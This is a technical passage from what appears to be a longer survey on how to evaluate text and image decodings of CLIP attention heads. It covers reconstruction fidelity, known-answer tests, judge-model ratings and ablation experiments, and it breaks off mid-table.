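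The decoded images suggested that the projector discards information. If so, a simple classifier should do worse with the projector's output than with the vector below it, which can be tested without the generator. Across four encoders, the classifier's ImageNet accuracy was about 8 to 10 percentage points lower with the projector's output. This agrees with the images, although accuracy alone doesn't show which information the projector removed.

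A similar test could work for L47H14, whose decoded image looks like a snake. A viewer might guess that the head writes towards "snake", but it could also write towards scales, coils or a sandy background. These possibilities imply different responses to photographs of a coiled rope, a lizard and an empty desert. Comparing the head's contributions on such photographs with the matching captions would separate them, and the result wouldn't depend on how much the decoded image looked like a snake.

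## Measuring how much of a head's output a decoding keeps

A text decoding lists phrases, and a weighted sum of their embeddings has the same form as the head's output. One can therefore turn the decoding back into a vector and measure its fidelity, meaning how much of the original output it keeps. This measurement needs no viewer, so it avoids the biases of judging by eye, but its scope is narrower than many readers assume.

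### Three measures of fidelity

Let $x$ be a head's contribution on one image and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction from the decoding. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual formula for explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoding does no better than the head's average output. The cosine similarity $\cos(x, \hat{x})$ compares only directions.

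Cosine similarity and explained variance can give very different scores for the same decoding. If a head writes (5, 0.2) on indoor photographs and (5, −0.2) on outdoor ones, and the decoding returns (5, 0) for both, the cosine similarity is 0.999. The explained variance is 0, because the decoding has lost the only difference between the head's indoor and outdoor outputs.

Explained variance can also mislead, because it counts large variations more than small ones whether or not the model uses them. If a head writes ±3 on one coordinate and, independently, ±0.3 on another, a decoding that drops the second still keeps 99% of the variance, even though the classifier may depend entirely on the second.

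A replacement test addresses this by substituting $\hat{x}$ for $x$ in the model and measuring accuracy on a task. The result depends on the task, since a model could lose everything its seasons head writes and still distinguish a Chihuahua from a beagle. Accuracy also changes only when the top class changes, so a decoding can lose considerable information without affecting accuracy.

A replacement score needs a floor as well, namely the accuracy $A_{\text{abl}}$ after ablating the same components:

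$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{rec}} - A_{\text{abl}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{abl}}}$$

$A_{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $A_{\text{rec}}$ is its accuracy with reconstructions. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) is a good example of how to report reconstruction quality, although its model estimates the directions of particles instead of processing photographs. Replacing an internal vector with its reconstruction moved the estimated direction by 0.65° on average, while mean-ablation moved it by 56°, so the reconstruction avoided about 99% of the shift caused by ablation. Readers need the ablation figure to judge whether 0.65° is small.

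### Sixty phrases in a 64-dimensional space

Gandelsman and colleagues tested TextSpan by replacing the contribution of each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with its projection onto that head's phrases. They mean-ablated everything else. With 60 phrases per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

The test could have revealed a failure, because mean-ablating the heads too would have given every image the same vector and reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The projections therefore recovered about 97% of the available range. Part of the remaining loss comes from mean-ablating the MLPs, not from the phrases.

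They repeated the test with lists of 10 to 60 entries and two other pools of the same size. One contained the 3,498 most common English words, and the other contained 3,498 random vectors with no text attached. The phrases written by ChatGPT gave the highest accuracy at every list length.

Each head writes into only about 64 dimensions, and TextSpan projects every phrase vector onto them. Sixty independent directions therefore leave only about four dimensions uncovered, whatever phrases label them. This is much weaker compression than Gandelsman and colleagues' description suggests, which is that the method projects a 768-dimensional vector onto 60 dimensions. This argument is an inference from the matrix sizes and the published algorithm. It relies on the fact that a random $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space keeps, on average, a share $m/d$ of the variance.

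| Number of random directions | Variance kept, 64 dimensions | Variance kept, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1% |
| 20 | 31% | 3% |
| 40 | 63% | 5% |
| 60 | 94% | 8% |

The random pool in the actual test should do better than the middle column, because TextSpan selects the most useful vectors from thousands of candidates. High accuracy is therefore almost guaranteed at 60 entries.

The comparison with random vectors is most informative at 10 or 20 entries, where the choice of direction still matters. In the plot by Gandelsman and colleagues, the accuracy gap at these sizes shows how much the phrases contribute more clearly than the headline figure for 60 entries does.

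Even a wide gap there could arise either because the phrases describe the heads or because text embeddings in general tend to align with the directions in which photographs vary. A comparison with random vectors drawn evenly from all directions can't distinguish these explanations. Korznikov and colleagues use a stricter control in some of their experiments, with random vectors that share the covariance of the real data. The equivalent here would be random vectors with the covariance of the phrase embeddings. Another useful control would be to project each head onto a list that TextSpan made for a different head. If the borrowed list worked almost as well, the original list would be weak evidence about that head in particular.

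Trimming also weakens the labels because a phrase with no special relation to the head could enter the list through a small remnant of its embedding, which the reconstruction would use at full value. Even a random 768-dimensional vector has such a remnant, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.29 between the vector and its projection onto a 64-dimensional subspace. Reporting the similarity between each complete phrase vector and its trimmed version would show which phrases keep only a small remnant.

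### Reconstruction against readability

For SITH, Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity by the cosine similarity between each writing direction and its reconstruction. They also asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the coherence of each list from 1 to 5. They compared three ways of choosing 5, 10, 20 or 50 phrases:

| Selection rule | Fidelity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest phrases | Low, and barely improves with more phrases | High |
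| Reconstruction only | High | Low, even with 5 phrases |
| COMP (reconstruction plus coherence) | Close to reconstruction only | Close to nearest phrases |

A small example shows why the nearest phrases reconstruct poorly. Suppose a direction is (0.75, 0.66), and the pool again contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.44) and "striped" at (0, 1). The two nearest phrases are "crimson" and "red". Because both lie on the same side of the target, no positive mixture of them has a cosine similarity to it above 0.96. "Crimson" and "striped" reproduce the direction exactly, but they make a less unified list. The problem is worse with real phrases, because a pool of 1.35 million contains dozens of near-synonyms that can fill the list before any phrase with a different meaning is added.

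COMP's coherence ratings are high partly because the judge rates phrases on the same similarity that the algorithm selects for. The rating doesn't measure whether the phrases describe the vector. The comparison does show that COMP gains this readability with only a modest loss in reconstruction. Gentile and colleagues found the same pattern in each of the last four layers, with both scores rising towards the end of the network.

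None of the three rules reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 phrases. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some directions contain noise that no phrase can describe. The measurement may also be responsible. To compare a mix of phrases with the original direction, they map the mix from CLIP's 768-dimensional shared space back to the 1,024-dimensional residual stream, which can't restore the missing 256 dimensions. Even with no phrases involved, a random direction mapped to the shared space and back would have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the original. They also skip the step that would undo the final normalization, because including it gave worse results.

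Late heads may write mostly in directions that the conversions preserve, so 0.87 isn't a firm ceiling for them. Running each original direction through the same conversions without decoding it would give the actual ceiling and make fidelity scores easier to interpret.

### What the layer 23 test could have detected

Gentile and colleagues also replaced the writing directions of all heads in layer 23, the last layer, with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on four datasets, including ImageNet, Flowers 102 and Oxford Pets. They describe the loss in accuracy as negligible. As a lower baseline, they plot the accuracy with every head in the layer set to zero.

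A "negligible" drop in accuracy is stronger evidence for the reconstructions when that floor is far below the full model's score. Suppose the full model scores 75% and the reconstructed one 74%. If zeroing the layer gives 25%, the reconstructions recovered 98% of what the layer contributes. If zeroing gives 70%, they recovered only 80%, and even useless reconstructions couldn't have lowered accuracy by much more than five points. The floor differs between datasets, so the percentage recovered must be calculated separately for each.

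Zeroing may also make the test seem more sensitive than it is, since it usually disturbs a model more than mean-ablation, which would give a fairer floor. The test is also less demanding than the one for TextSpan, because it leaves intact the heads of the three preceding layers, which also write directly to the output. The TextSpan test left no other source of information about the image.

Accuracy can also stay high when the reconstructions are mediocre. The test changes only the directions in which heads write, while the reading directions and strengths stay exact. If every reconstructed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original and the errors pointed in random directions, then for a head output of length 1, each caption would keep 60% of its correct score. The error would have a length of 0.8, but spread over 1,024 dimensions it would change a typical caption's score by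 only about 0.025, so the ranking of captions might hardly change. Real errors are less random than this, but the calculation shows why a replacement test and the cosine similarity can't substitute for each other.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong words

Suppose a software bug shuffled the names in the text pool but left the embeddings alone. TextSpan would select the same vectors and its reconstructions would be just as accurate, but the printed phrases would be wrong. A coherence rating would probably reveal a random shuffle, but it would not reveal one that swapped all the colours with all the seasons, because every list would still have a theme.

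CLIP's text encoder ties each phrase to a particular vector. But a vector can have many good reconstructions, and only some of them correspond to what the model represents. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They built vectors of 100 numbers, each a sum of about 20 directions drawn from a list of 3,200, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, even though three had found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth had found 43%.

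Their results on a real language model support the same conclusion. Autoencoders with key parts held at or near random values explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained ones. These percentages don't apply to TextSpan and SITH, which take their directions from a text encoder rather than learning them as sparse autoencoders do. But the underlying problem still affects both methods, because a text pool also contains far more directions than the space has dimensions.

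High fidelity therefore shows that a decoding kept the information in a head's output, but not that the words describe it. Low fidelity is more conclusive, because a list that reconstructs little of the vector can't be a complete description, however sensible it sounds. If a single untrimmed phrase vector nearly matched a writing direction, that would be real evidence that CLIP treats the two alike. A good match from 50 phrases combined is much weaker evidence for any one of them.

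### Re-encoding generated pictures

No formula turns a generated picture back into the vector that produced it. Takatsuki and colleagues calculated the similarity between each head's picture and the input photograph, so their scores don't measure fidelity to the head. The nearest equivalent to a reconstruction score comes from running the picture through the encoder and comparing the result with the original vector.

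Such a check can reveal failures that are not visible in the picture. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained image generators on the last internal features of three ImageNet classifiers. Some generators received the full grid of features, with one vector per location, and others received only the average vector. The pictures made from the average vector had acceptable quality by FID, a measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. But when Neukirch and colleagues re-encoded the pictures, the classifier gave the original top class for only 18–23% of those made from the average vector, compared with 63–81% of those made from the full grid.

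They also report cosine similarities of 0.09–0.18 between the feature grids for the single-vector pictures, but that comparison is harsh because these generators never received the layout. The missing layout doesn't explain the class result as well. The classifiers average their features before choosing a class, so a picture that reproduced the average vector exactly would have received the same class. Most of the pictures had therefore lost something important from the vector they were supposed to show.

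A better-looking picture can be less faithful to the original features. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, compared several such generators on five encoders. FeatInv scored best on every encoder for image quality judged without the original photograph, but after re-encoding, its pictures were further from the original features than those of Perera and colleagues' own method on all five. With DINOv3, for example, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.063 for FeatInv and 0.041 for their method.

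Their results also show that the distance has no fixed scale across encoders. The same method gave a distance of 0.041 on DINOv3 and 0.591 on Swin, even though its Swin pictures were closer to the original photographs by a standard perceptual measure. A re-encoding score therefore needs reference values from the same encoder, such as the similarity between unrelated photographs. In CLIP, that similarity is far from zero. The shared vector that Levi and Gilboa measured in ViT-B/32 implies an average of about 0.47.

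For a single head, the choice of comparison matters even more, because the embedding of a complete picture contains the outputs of every component and wouldn't match one head's vector even if the picture were perfect. It is sensible to compare the same head's outputs on the photograph and on the generated picture, after subtracting its average output from both. Without the subtraction, the head that writes (5, 0.2) indoors and (5, −0.2) outdoors would score 0.997 for a picture of the wrong kind of place. Pictures decoded from other heads would provide a random control.

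A high score would show that something in the picture makes the head respond as it did to the photograph, but it wouldn't detect details that the generator invented and the head ignores. A low score could simply mean that the generator can't draw the information in the vector.

A second encoder helps to rule out matches that depend on quirks of the first. Neukirch and colleagues ran two other classifiers on pictures made from SwinV2's full feature grids. These classifiers assigned the original photograph's class to 77% and 79% of the pictures, compared with 81% for SwinV2 itself, so the match must have rested largely on content that other models could use. Heads have no exact counterparts in another encoder, so for a head decoding, a second encoder can check only the picture's visible content, and head outputs have to be compared within the original model.

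## Checking decodings against known answers and human or model judges

No one has a list of what the heads of a vision transformer represent, so evaluators can't check a decoding directly. Instead, they use cases where they know the answer for some other reason, look at the photographs a head responds to, or ask a person or a judge model whether a description makes sense. The further a check is from the head's actual output, the more kinds of wrong label it can miss.

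### The photograph's class as the known answer

ImageNet's labels make it possible to check whether an internal vector contains the right class. Vilas and colleagues turned this into a score called class identifiability. They project the vector onto the classifier's classes and compute

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

where $k$ is the position of the correct class in the ranking, counting from zero, and $|C|$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, first place gives 1 and a random order gives about 0.5 on average. A score of 0.95 sounds excellent, but it puts the correct class in 51st place, where someone reading the top ten would never see it. The share of vectors that score exactly 1 is a stricter measure.

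The baseline is the same architecture with random weights, which shows how often the correct class ranks first without any learning. If 49 tokens each guessed independently among 1,000 classes, at least one would be right in about 5% of images. In the trained ViT-B/32, at least one token was right in 95.58% of images, far more than in the untrained model.

The class information therefore comes from training, but a token can encode the class even if its patch doesn't show the object. In ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 56.24% of the tokens outside the object, and for 38.68% of them after Vilas and colleagues removed the object's tokens from the input. The model has presumably learned which surroundings go with which class. A patch of grass that decodes to "impala" passes the test even if it shows no part of the animal.

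A common alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict the class from internal vectors. Vilas and colleagues trained one for every layer and token position of ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more often than the projection did. However, a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Vilas and colleagues removed tokens in order of their probe scores and measured the model's accuracy. The scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered for accuracy, whereas an ordering from their own framework did. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the second ordering used gradients of the class token's error instead of the identifiability scores, and the gradients may explain much of its success.

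Vilas and colleagues scored tokens rather than heads. One could also calculate $r$ for a head's contribution, but a low score would be ambiguous because the output of a head that encodes season or colour need not identify the class. Testing such a head requires photographs with a known season or colour.

### Planting an answer in the image

In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of known answers on vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model. They decoded image tokens inside the language model and checked whether the ten most probable words included the right one for a shape, colour, object, attribute or relation. For Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens succeeded 54.66% of the time, averaged over tasks and layers, compared with 25.12% for Patchscopes, an earlier method that moves the vector being decoded into a different prompt.

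iLens runs the chosen token through the remaining layers but stops it from attending to any other token. Without that restriction, a decoder could fetch the answer from elsewhere in the image. The success criterion is generous in another respect, because only one of an object's tokens has to produce the word. An object that covers 20 tokens gets up to 200 words in which to be right.

A similar test addresses individual heads, which this one does not. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) placed random English words on 1,024 photographs and prompted vision-language models to transcribe them. Because the words were random, the background gave no clue to them, unlike the grass around an impala. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and averaged the probability it gave to the correct word. Mean-ablating the top-scoring 10% of heads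 left the models unable to do the task, while ablating the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

The label "reads text" was justified for these heads but too narrow. When Feucht and colleagues redirected the same heads to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers". A test with planted answers can confirm that a head conveys the planted property, but can't rule out that it conveys others.

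The heads in this experiment are in the language model, not the image encoder, but the same design would work for CLIP. The TextSpan list for L22H8 in ViT-L/14 consists of letters, so one could draw each letter of the alphabet on many backgrounds, subtract the head's average contribution from its contribution for each image, and rank the 26 phrases like "A photo with the letter V" by their dot product with the result. Guessing would rank the right letter first 3.8% of the time, and running the same test on other heads would show how much of any success is specific to L22H8.

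### Labels from the model's own classifier

For a model trained on ImageNet, the class vectors can also provide reference labels for each component. Balasubramanian and colleagues used such labels to test CompAlign, which translates contributions from other vision transformers into CLIP's space. They ran TextSpan on the components of DeiT with DeiT's own class vectors and took the top ten classes for each component as ground truth. They then translated the components, ran TextSpan with CLIP's embeddings of the class names, and counted exact matches.

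| Translation | Share of the ten classes that match | Cosine distance to CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map per component, no orthogonality penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Two random lists of ten classes out of 1,000 would have a match rate of 0.01, so all three translations beat chance. Even so, the full method recovers fewer than two of the ten reference classes on average.

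The cosine distances look much better for two reasons. Errors in single components can cancel in the sum, and CLIP's image embeddings share a large common vector. Based on Levi and Gilboa's measurements of ViT-B/32, a translation that returned this common vector for every photograph would have a distance of about 0.32. The improvement from 0.23 to 0.17 should therefore be judged against a baseline near 0.32, not 1. Overall alignment can thus be good even when most of the labels for individual heads differ.

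The match rate gives no credit for "bookstore" in place of "library". The reference labels come from TextSpan, whose greedy choices can depend on small differences. CLIP's vector for "wardrobe" may also relate to its other class vectors differently than DeiT's does, so even a perfect translation could produce a different list. Running the reference procedure separately on two halves of ImageNet and comparing the results would show how high a match rate to expect at best. A match rate of 0.185 would be poor if the two halves agreed on nine classes out of ten, but respectable if they agreed on three.

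The ranking of the three translations, which favours CompAlign, is more trustworthy than the absolute rates. But a phrase list for a single translated head is still too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

### What outlines of objects test

Gandelsman and colleagues also score their segmentations against known answers, which are outlines that people drew around objects. They take the map of each patch's contribution to the class caption, subtract the average map over all ImageNet captions, and apply a threshold to separate object from background. This method labeled 75.21% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.27% for GradCAM, the best earlier method by this measure.

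Each patch's score is a sum over all layers and heads, and the calculation doesn't use the TextSpan lists. The result supports splitting the representation by patch, but it isn't evidence for any head's label. Gandelsman and colleagues also show heatmaps for single heads, but they don't score them. For example, the Eiffel Tower stands out in the heatmap for L22H13 and the phrase "Photo taken in Paris, France". Scoring these heatmaps would require outlines of the property in the head's label, such as triangles for a shape head.

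### Retrieving the images a head responds to

When no labels exist, one can compare a head's description with the images on which the head scores highest. Gandelsman and colleagues took the first phrase in a head's list and retrieved the four images whose head contributions had the largest dot product with that phrase. By eye, the images matched the phrases, including for randomly selected heads.

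Some of that match comes from CLIP's training. CLIP learned to align photographs with captions, so ranking by similarity to "winter" will favour snowy scenes whenever a head passes on even a little general content. Repeating the search with the same phrase and other heads would show how much of the match this explains. If the letters head also retrieves snow for "winter", the snowy pictures are weak evidence about the seasons head.

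Gentile and colleagues avoided this circularity by using each writing direction itself to rank the images in CC12M by similarity. A judge model then rated how well the top images fit SITH's phrases. The ratings were high in all of the last four layers, especially the final one. TextSpan did worse, both with its original text pool and with ConceptNet, but it used one list for a whole head, while SITH used a separate list for each direction.

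However, the search compares each direction with the image's embedding at that layer, which includes the output of every earlier component. It doesn't use the head's own output, so the test can validate the words for a direction but not the claim that the head uses it. Random directions would make a good control, because the top few of 12 million images might look alike for almost any direction.

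### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Looking only at the top images also misses a common type of error. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates it with a unit that responds only to pets and a test set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall: share of activating images that fit | Precision: share of fitting images that activate | Overlap (IoU) |
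|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rating a description against a unit's top images measures only recall, so "animal" scores as well as "pet" for a unit that responds only to pets. Showing that "animal" is too broad requires images that fit the description but don't activate the unit, such as a picture of a bear.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by corrupting labels that were known to be correct. In one test, they randomly removed half of the images labeled as examples of the concept, which makes the description too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of examples by adding random images, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should fall in both tests, but recall never fell when they added examples. Correlation fell in more than 99% of cases in both tests, and it also best identified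 the correct description of units with a known role. Cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed too. They consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be sound.

Their framework covers units that output a single number and excludes attention heads, which output a vector. But the dot product of a head's contribution with a phrase vector is a single number for each image. One could correlate this number with human judgements of whether the phrase fits each photograph in a random sample. This would test one phrase at a time rather than the head's whole role.

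### Generating images from the label

The reverse of retrieval starts from the words. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give a neuron's description to a text-to-image model, run the generated pictures through the network, and compare the neuron's activations with those for ordinary control photographs. Their main score is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the control does:

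$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

Here $A_0$ contains the activations for $n$ control photographs and $A_1$ contains those for $m$ generated pictures. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A second score, the mean activation difference, is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues first applied the test to output neurons, whose classes are known. In ViT-B/16, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.99 and random labels 0.49. For neurons just below the output, whose correct labels are unknown, three labelling methods scored 0.53, 0.78 and 0.89. INVERT scored highest, but it had an advantage because it chooses its labels by maximizing AUC.

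Both scores failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test for descriptions that are too narrow. Every generated picture of a dog would activate the pet unit, so "dog" would score as high as "pet". "Animal" would score lower, because some of the pictures would show bears. Generation can therefore reveal labels that are too broad, and retrieval can reveal ones that are too narrow, so an evaluator without labelled photographs should use both.

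The scores also depend on the text-to-image model and its prompt, so a low score can result from the generator rather than the label. Kopf and colleagues tried two generators and five prompts. A badly worded prompt gave the least realistic pictures, close-up prompts worked best for objects, and a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes. One labelling method often returned abstract phrases such as "white areas", which are hard for a generator to draw, and this probably lowered its score.

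Kopf and colleagues measured realism with CLIP ViT-B/32, so applying their procedure to a CLIP head would use one CLIP model to help judge another. A method can overlap with its test in other ways. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to explain neurons in vision models, searches by generating images of candidate concepts much as CoSy does, so it should do well on a test that consists of such images.

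### The Concept Consistency Score

The cheapest tests use only the words. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, introduced the Concept Consistency Score for heads in the last four layers of CLIP models. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Run TextSpan to get five phrases for the head.
2. Show ChatGPT five hand-labelled examples and have it name the concept that the phrases share.
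3. Ask GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet whether each phrase fits that concept, and count the phrases that all three accept.

The score runs from 0 to 5. One head in ViT-L/14 was labelled "People", and all five of its phrases fit the label, including "A photo of a woman" and "Playful siblings". A head labelled "Professions" scored at most 1, with phrases such as "A leg" and "Urban street fashion".

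The score measures whether five phrases fit a label that ChatGPT derived from the same five phrases. Steps 2 and 3 don't use images or the head's output. Like SITH's coherence ratings, the score measures how readable a list is, not whether it is correct.

A very broad label can also earn a perfect score. Ten heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 5, and their labels include "Locations", "Colors" and "Animals", but also "Creative", "Stylistic" and, for two heads, "Visual". Almost any phrase about an image fits "Visual", so this is the "animal" problem again. Pairing each label with phrases from other heads would reveal it, because a judge would probably accept "Visual" for those phrases too.

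#### What pruning the high-scoring heads did

Madasu and colleagues then set the attention weights of selected heads to zero and measured classification accuracy. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, pruning the heads that scored 5 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.22% to 51.70%, while pruning those that scored 0 or 1 lowered it only to 65.38%. But the published distribution of scores shows ten heads in the first group and four in the second, so much of the difference could come from the number of heads pruned.

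A second comparison fixes this by pruning equal numbers of random heads, excluding the high-scoring ones and averaging over five draws. Accuracy fell much less than when the high-scoring heads were pruned. However, this control doesn't account for depth. Six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the final layer, while ten heads drawn at random from the other 38 in the last four layers would include fewer than two from the final layer on average. Since late heads have the largest direct effects in CLIP, the position of the high-scoring heads may explain part of the drop. Pruning random heads from the same layers as the high-scoring ones would show whether it does.

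There are exceptions. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data, pruning the low-scoring heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 7.4 points, while pruning the high-scoring heads lowered it by 3.9. In the LAION version of ViT-L/14, pruning either group raised accuracy on Oxford Pets.

Even a clean result would show only that heads with coherent lists matter, not that their labels are right. Another experiment by Madasu and colleagues comes closer to testing the labels. In ViT-B/16, pruning only the heads labeled as location heads reduced accuracy at recognizing the country in a photograph from 22.81% to 14.09%, while pruning heads with unrelated labels had little effect. This pattern would be unlikely if the location labels were wrong.

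### How far to trust a judge

Madasu and colleagues compared their judges with a person, one of the authors, on 100 phrases from three models. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The kappa values were high, between 0.81 and 0.83. If the person and the judges each accepted 70% of the phrases, for example, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on about 92%. But each head's score depends on five such decisions. If disagreements were independent, the person and the judges would differ on at least one phrase for about a third of heads, and one difference is enough to move a head out of the top group.

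An earlier count by hand gave less reassuring results. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, measured the share of heads with at least three phrases that match the label. One can calculate the same share from the published distribution of the 2025 scores.

| Model and training data | Counted by hand, 2024 | Three judge models, 2025 |
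|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 43.7% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 14.5% | 62.6% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35.4% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 16.6% | 77.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45.3% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 56.2% | 84.4% |

The judges' shares are higher for every model, even though requiring all three judges to agree should have lowered them. The share of "interpretable" heads in the same model can more than quadruple depending on the procedure. This doesn't prove that the judges are lenient, because the labels and the number of phrases per head may have changed between the two studies.

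Requiring three judges to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors all three share. All three accepted "Image with leopard print patterns" for a head labelled "Animals". The phrase arguably describes a texture, and a head that responds to spotted fabric would belong in a different category.

That decision probably also depends on the wording of the question. For example, a judge may answer yes more often to "Is this phrase related to animals?" than to "Does this phrase describe an animal?" Madasu and colleagues don't report varying the question, and the main text of Gentile and colleagues doesn't compare their image judge with human raters. Anyone who uses a judge model should calibrate it by asking the question in several wordings, including labels from the wrong heads, and having several people who don't know the hypothesis rate a sample.

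### When text and image decodings agree

Two decoding methods can agree and both be wrong if they share a source of error. Suppose TextSpan lists winter phrases for a head, and an image generator turns the same head's contribution into a snowy landscape. Both methods start from the same vector, so if someone extracted the wrong head, both would describe that head. Both also depend on what CLIP learned from its captions. SITH described a blue direction in ViT-H/14 partly as "facebooks", and a generator given the same direction could draw the company's logo. Their agreement would then strengthen the wrong conclusion that the direction represents Facebook.

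Shared errors make agreement between two methods weaker evidence that a label is right. Suppose each method picks the right label out of 20 for 70% of heads. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, a label they agree on is right 99% of the time. If a common cause instead leads both methods to the same wrong label for 15% of heads, while each is still right for 70% of heads overall, a label they agree on is right only 79% of the time.

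Using CLIP similarity to measure how well the pictures match the phrases would add a third step with the same weakness. It would be better to have people describe the pictures without seeing the phrases.

Disagreement between TextSpan and a generated picture is also hard to interpret, because TextSpan describes how a head's output varies over many images, while the picture shows its output on one. Comparing a head's scores with human labels of photographs is a more independent check. If a head's score for "winter" tracks people's judgements of the season across a random sample, the evidence no longer depends only on CLIP's associations.

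## Testing decodings by removing or editing heads

If a decoding correctly describes what a head contributes, removing the head should weaken that content in the model's output and change little else. For example, TextSpan describes one CLIP head with four seasons. Without that head, CLIP should get worse at telling winter from summer but still recognize a dog. Because this test changes the model instead of only observing it, it can expose a wrong label even if the phrases are coherent and fit the photographs the head responds to.

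Both halves of the prediction need measuring. Let $A_t$ be the accuracy on a task that depends on the decoded concept and $A_o$ the accuracy on other tasks, with a prime for the values after the removal. A simple measure of specificity is the difference between the two relative losses:

$$S = \frac{A_t - A_t'}{A_t} - \frac{A_o - A_o'}{A_o}$$

Suppose removing one set of heads lowers accuracy at naming seasons from 80% to 40% and accuracy at naming objects from 90% to 81%. The relative losses are 50% and 10%, so $S$ is 0.4. If removing another set lowers the two accuracies to 40% and 45%, $S$ is 0. The second set matters just as much for naming seasons, but it would be wrong to call its members season heads.

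### What each kind of removal tests

The head that writes (5, 0.2) on indoor photographs and (5, −0.2) on outdoor ones has an average output of (5, 0). Suppose it writes (3, 0) on random noise. Researchers could then intervene on an indoor photograph in several ways:

| Intervention | What the head now writes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-ablation | (5, 0) | (0, −0.2) |
| Replacement with its output on noise | (3, 0) | (−2, −0.2) |
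| Zero-ablation | (0, 0) | (−5, −0.2) |
| Sign inversion | (−5, −0.2) | (−10, −0.4) |

The decoding "indoor or outdoor" concerns only the second coordinate. Mean-ablation changes only that coordinate, so it is the cleanest test of the decoding. Zero-ablation also deletes the constant 5. If later layers rely on that constant, the resulting damage will look like a lack of specificity. Sign inversion doubles every change, which makes weak effects easier to detect but pushes the model further from its normal state.

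Evaluators also have to choose between measuring direct and total effects. In the toy model from the first section, removing head A and letting head B recompute lowers the "zebra" score as well as the "striped" score. "Striped" would then seem too narrow a label, although A's own vector contains nothing about zebras. TextSpan and the Diffusion Steering Lens (DSL) both decode direct effects, so the matching test removes the head's vector and holds later components fixed. Measuring the total effect is still useful for finding out how much the model depends on the head.

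Finally, one can remove a single head or a set of heads. Removing a set helps if several heads do the same job, but the result then applies to the set as a whole. If three correctly labelled heads in a set of ten produce the entire effect, the labels of the other seven can seem correct even when they are wrong. Putting the heads back one at a time would help to find the mislabelled ones.

### Does resemblance predict damage?

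Takatsuki and colleagues tested DSL by ablation in two ways. They first ablated heads of ViT-bigG/14 and measured the cosine similarity between the model's output before and after. They compared this similarity with how closely each head's decoded picture resembled the input. They reasoned that if the pictures show what the heads contribute, removing a head whose picture closely resembles the input should change the output more.

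With DSL, heads with a close resemblance tended to cause larger losses. The points for Diffusion Lens were more tightly clustered and showed less correlation. The text gives no correlation coefficient for either method, so readers have to judge the strength of the relationship from a scatter plot of results for photographs with a flower added.

A correlation could arise even if the pictures are inaccurate. Very weak heads produce noisy pictures even at a steering strength of 100, and removing them does little damage, so the length of a head's output could affect both picture quality and damage. Comparing only heads with outputs of similar length would show whether the content of the picture predicts anything beyond what length does.

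The measure of damage also misses some effects. Suppose the model's output, ignoring the final normalization, is (7, 7), where the first coordinate is the component along the vector that all CLIP image embeddings share and the second represents the content of this photograph.

| Head writes | Output without the head | Cosine similarity with (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (6, 6) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (7, 6) | 0.997 |
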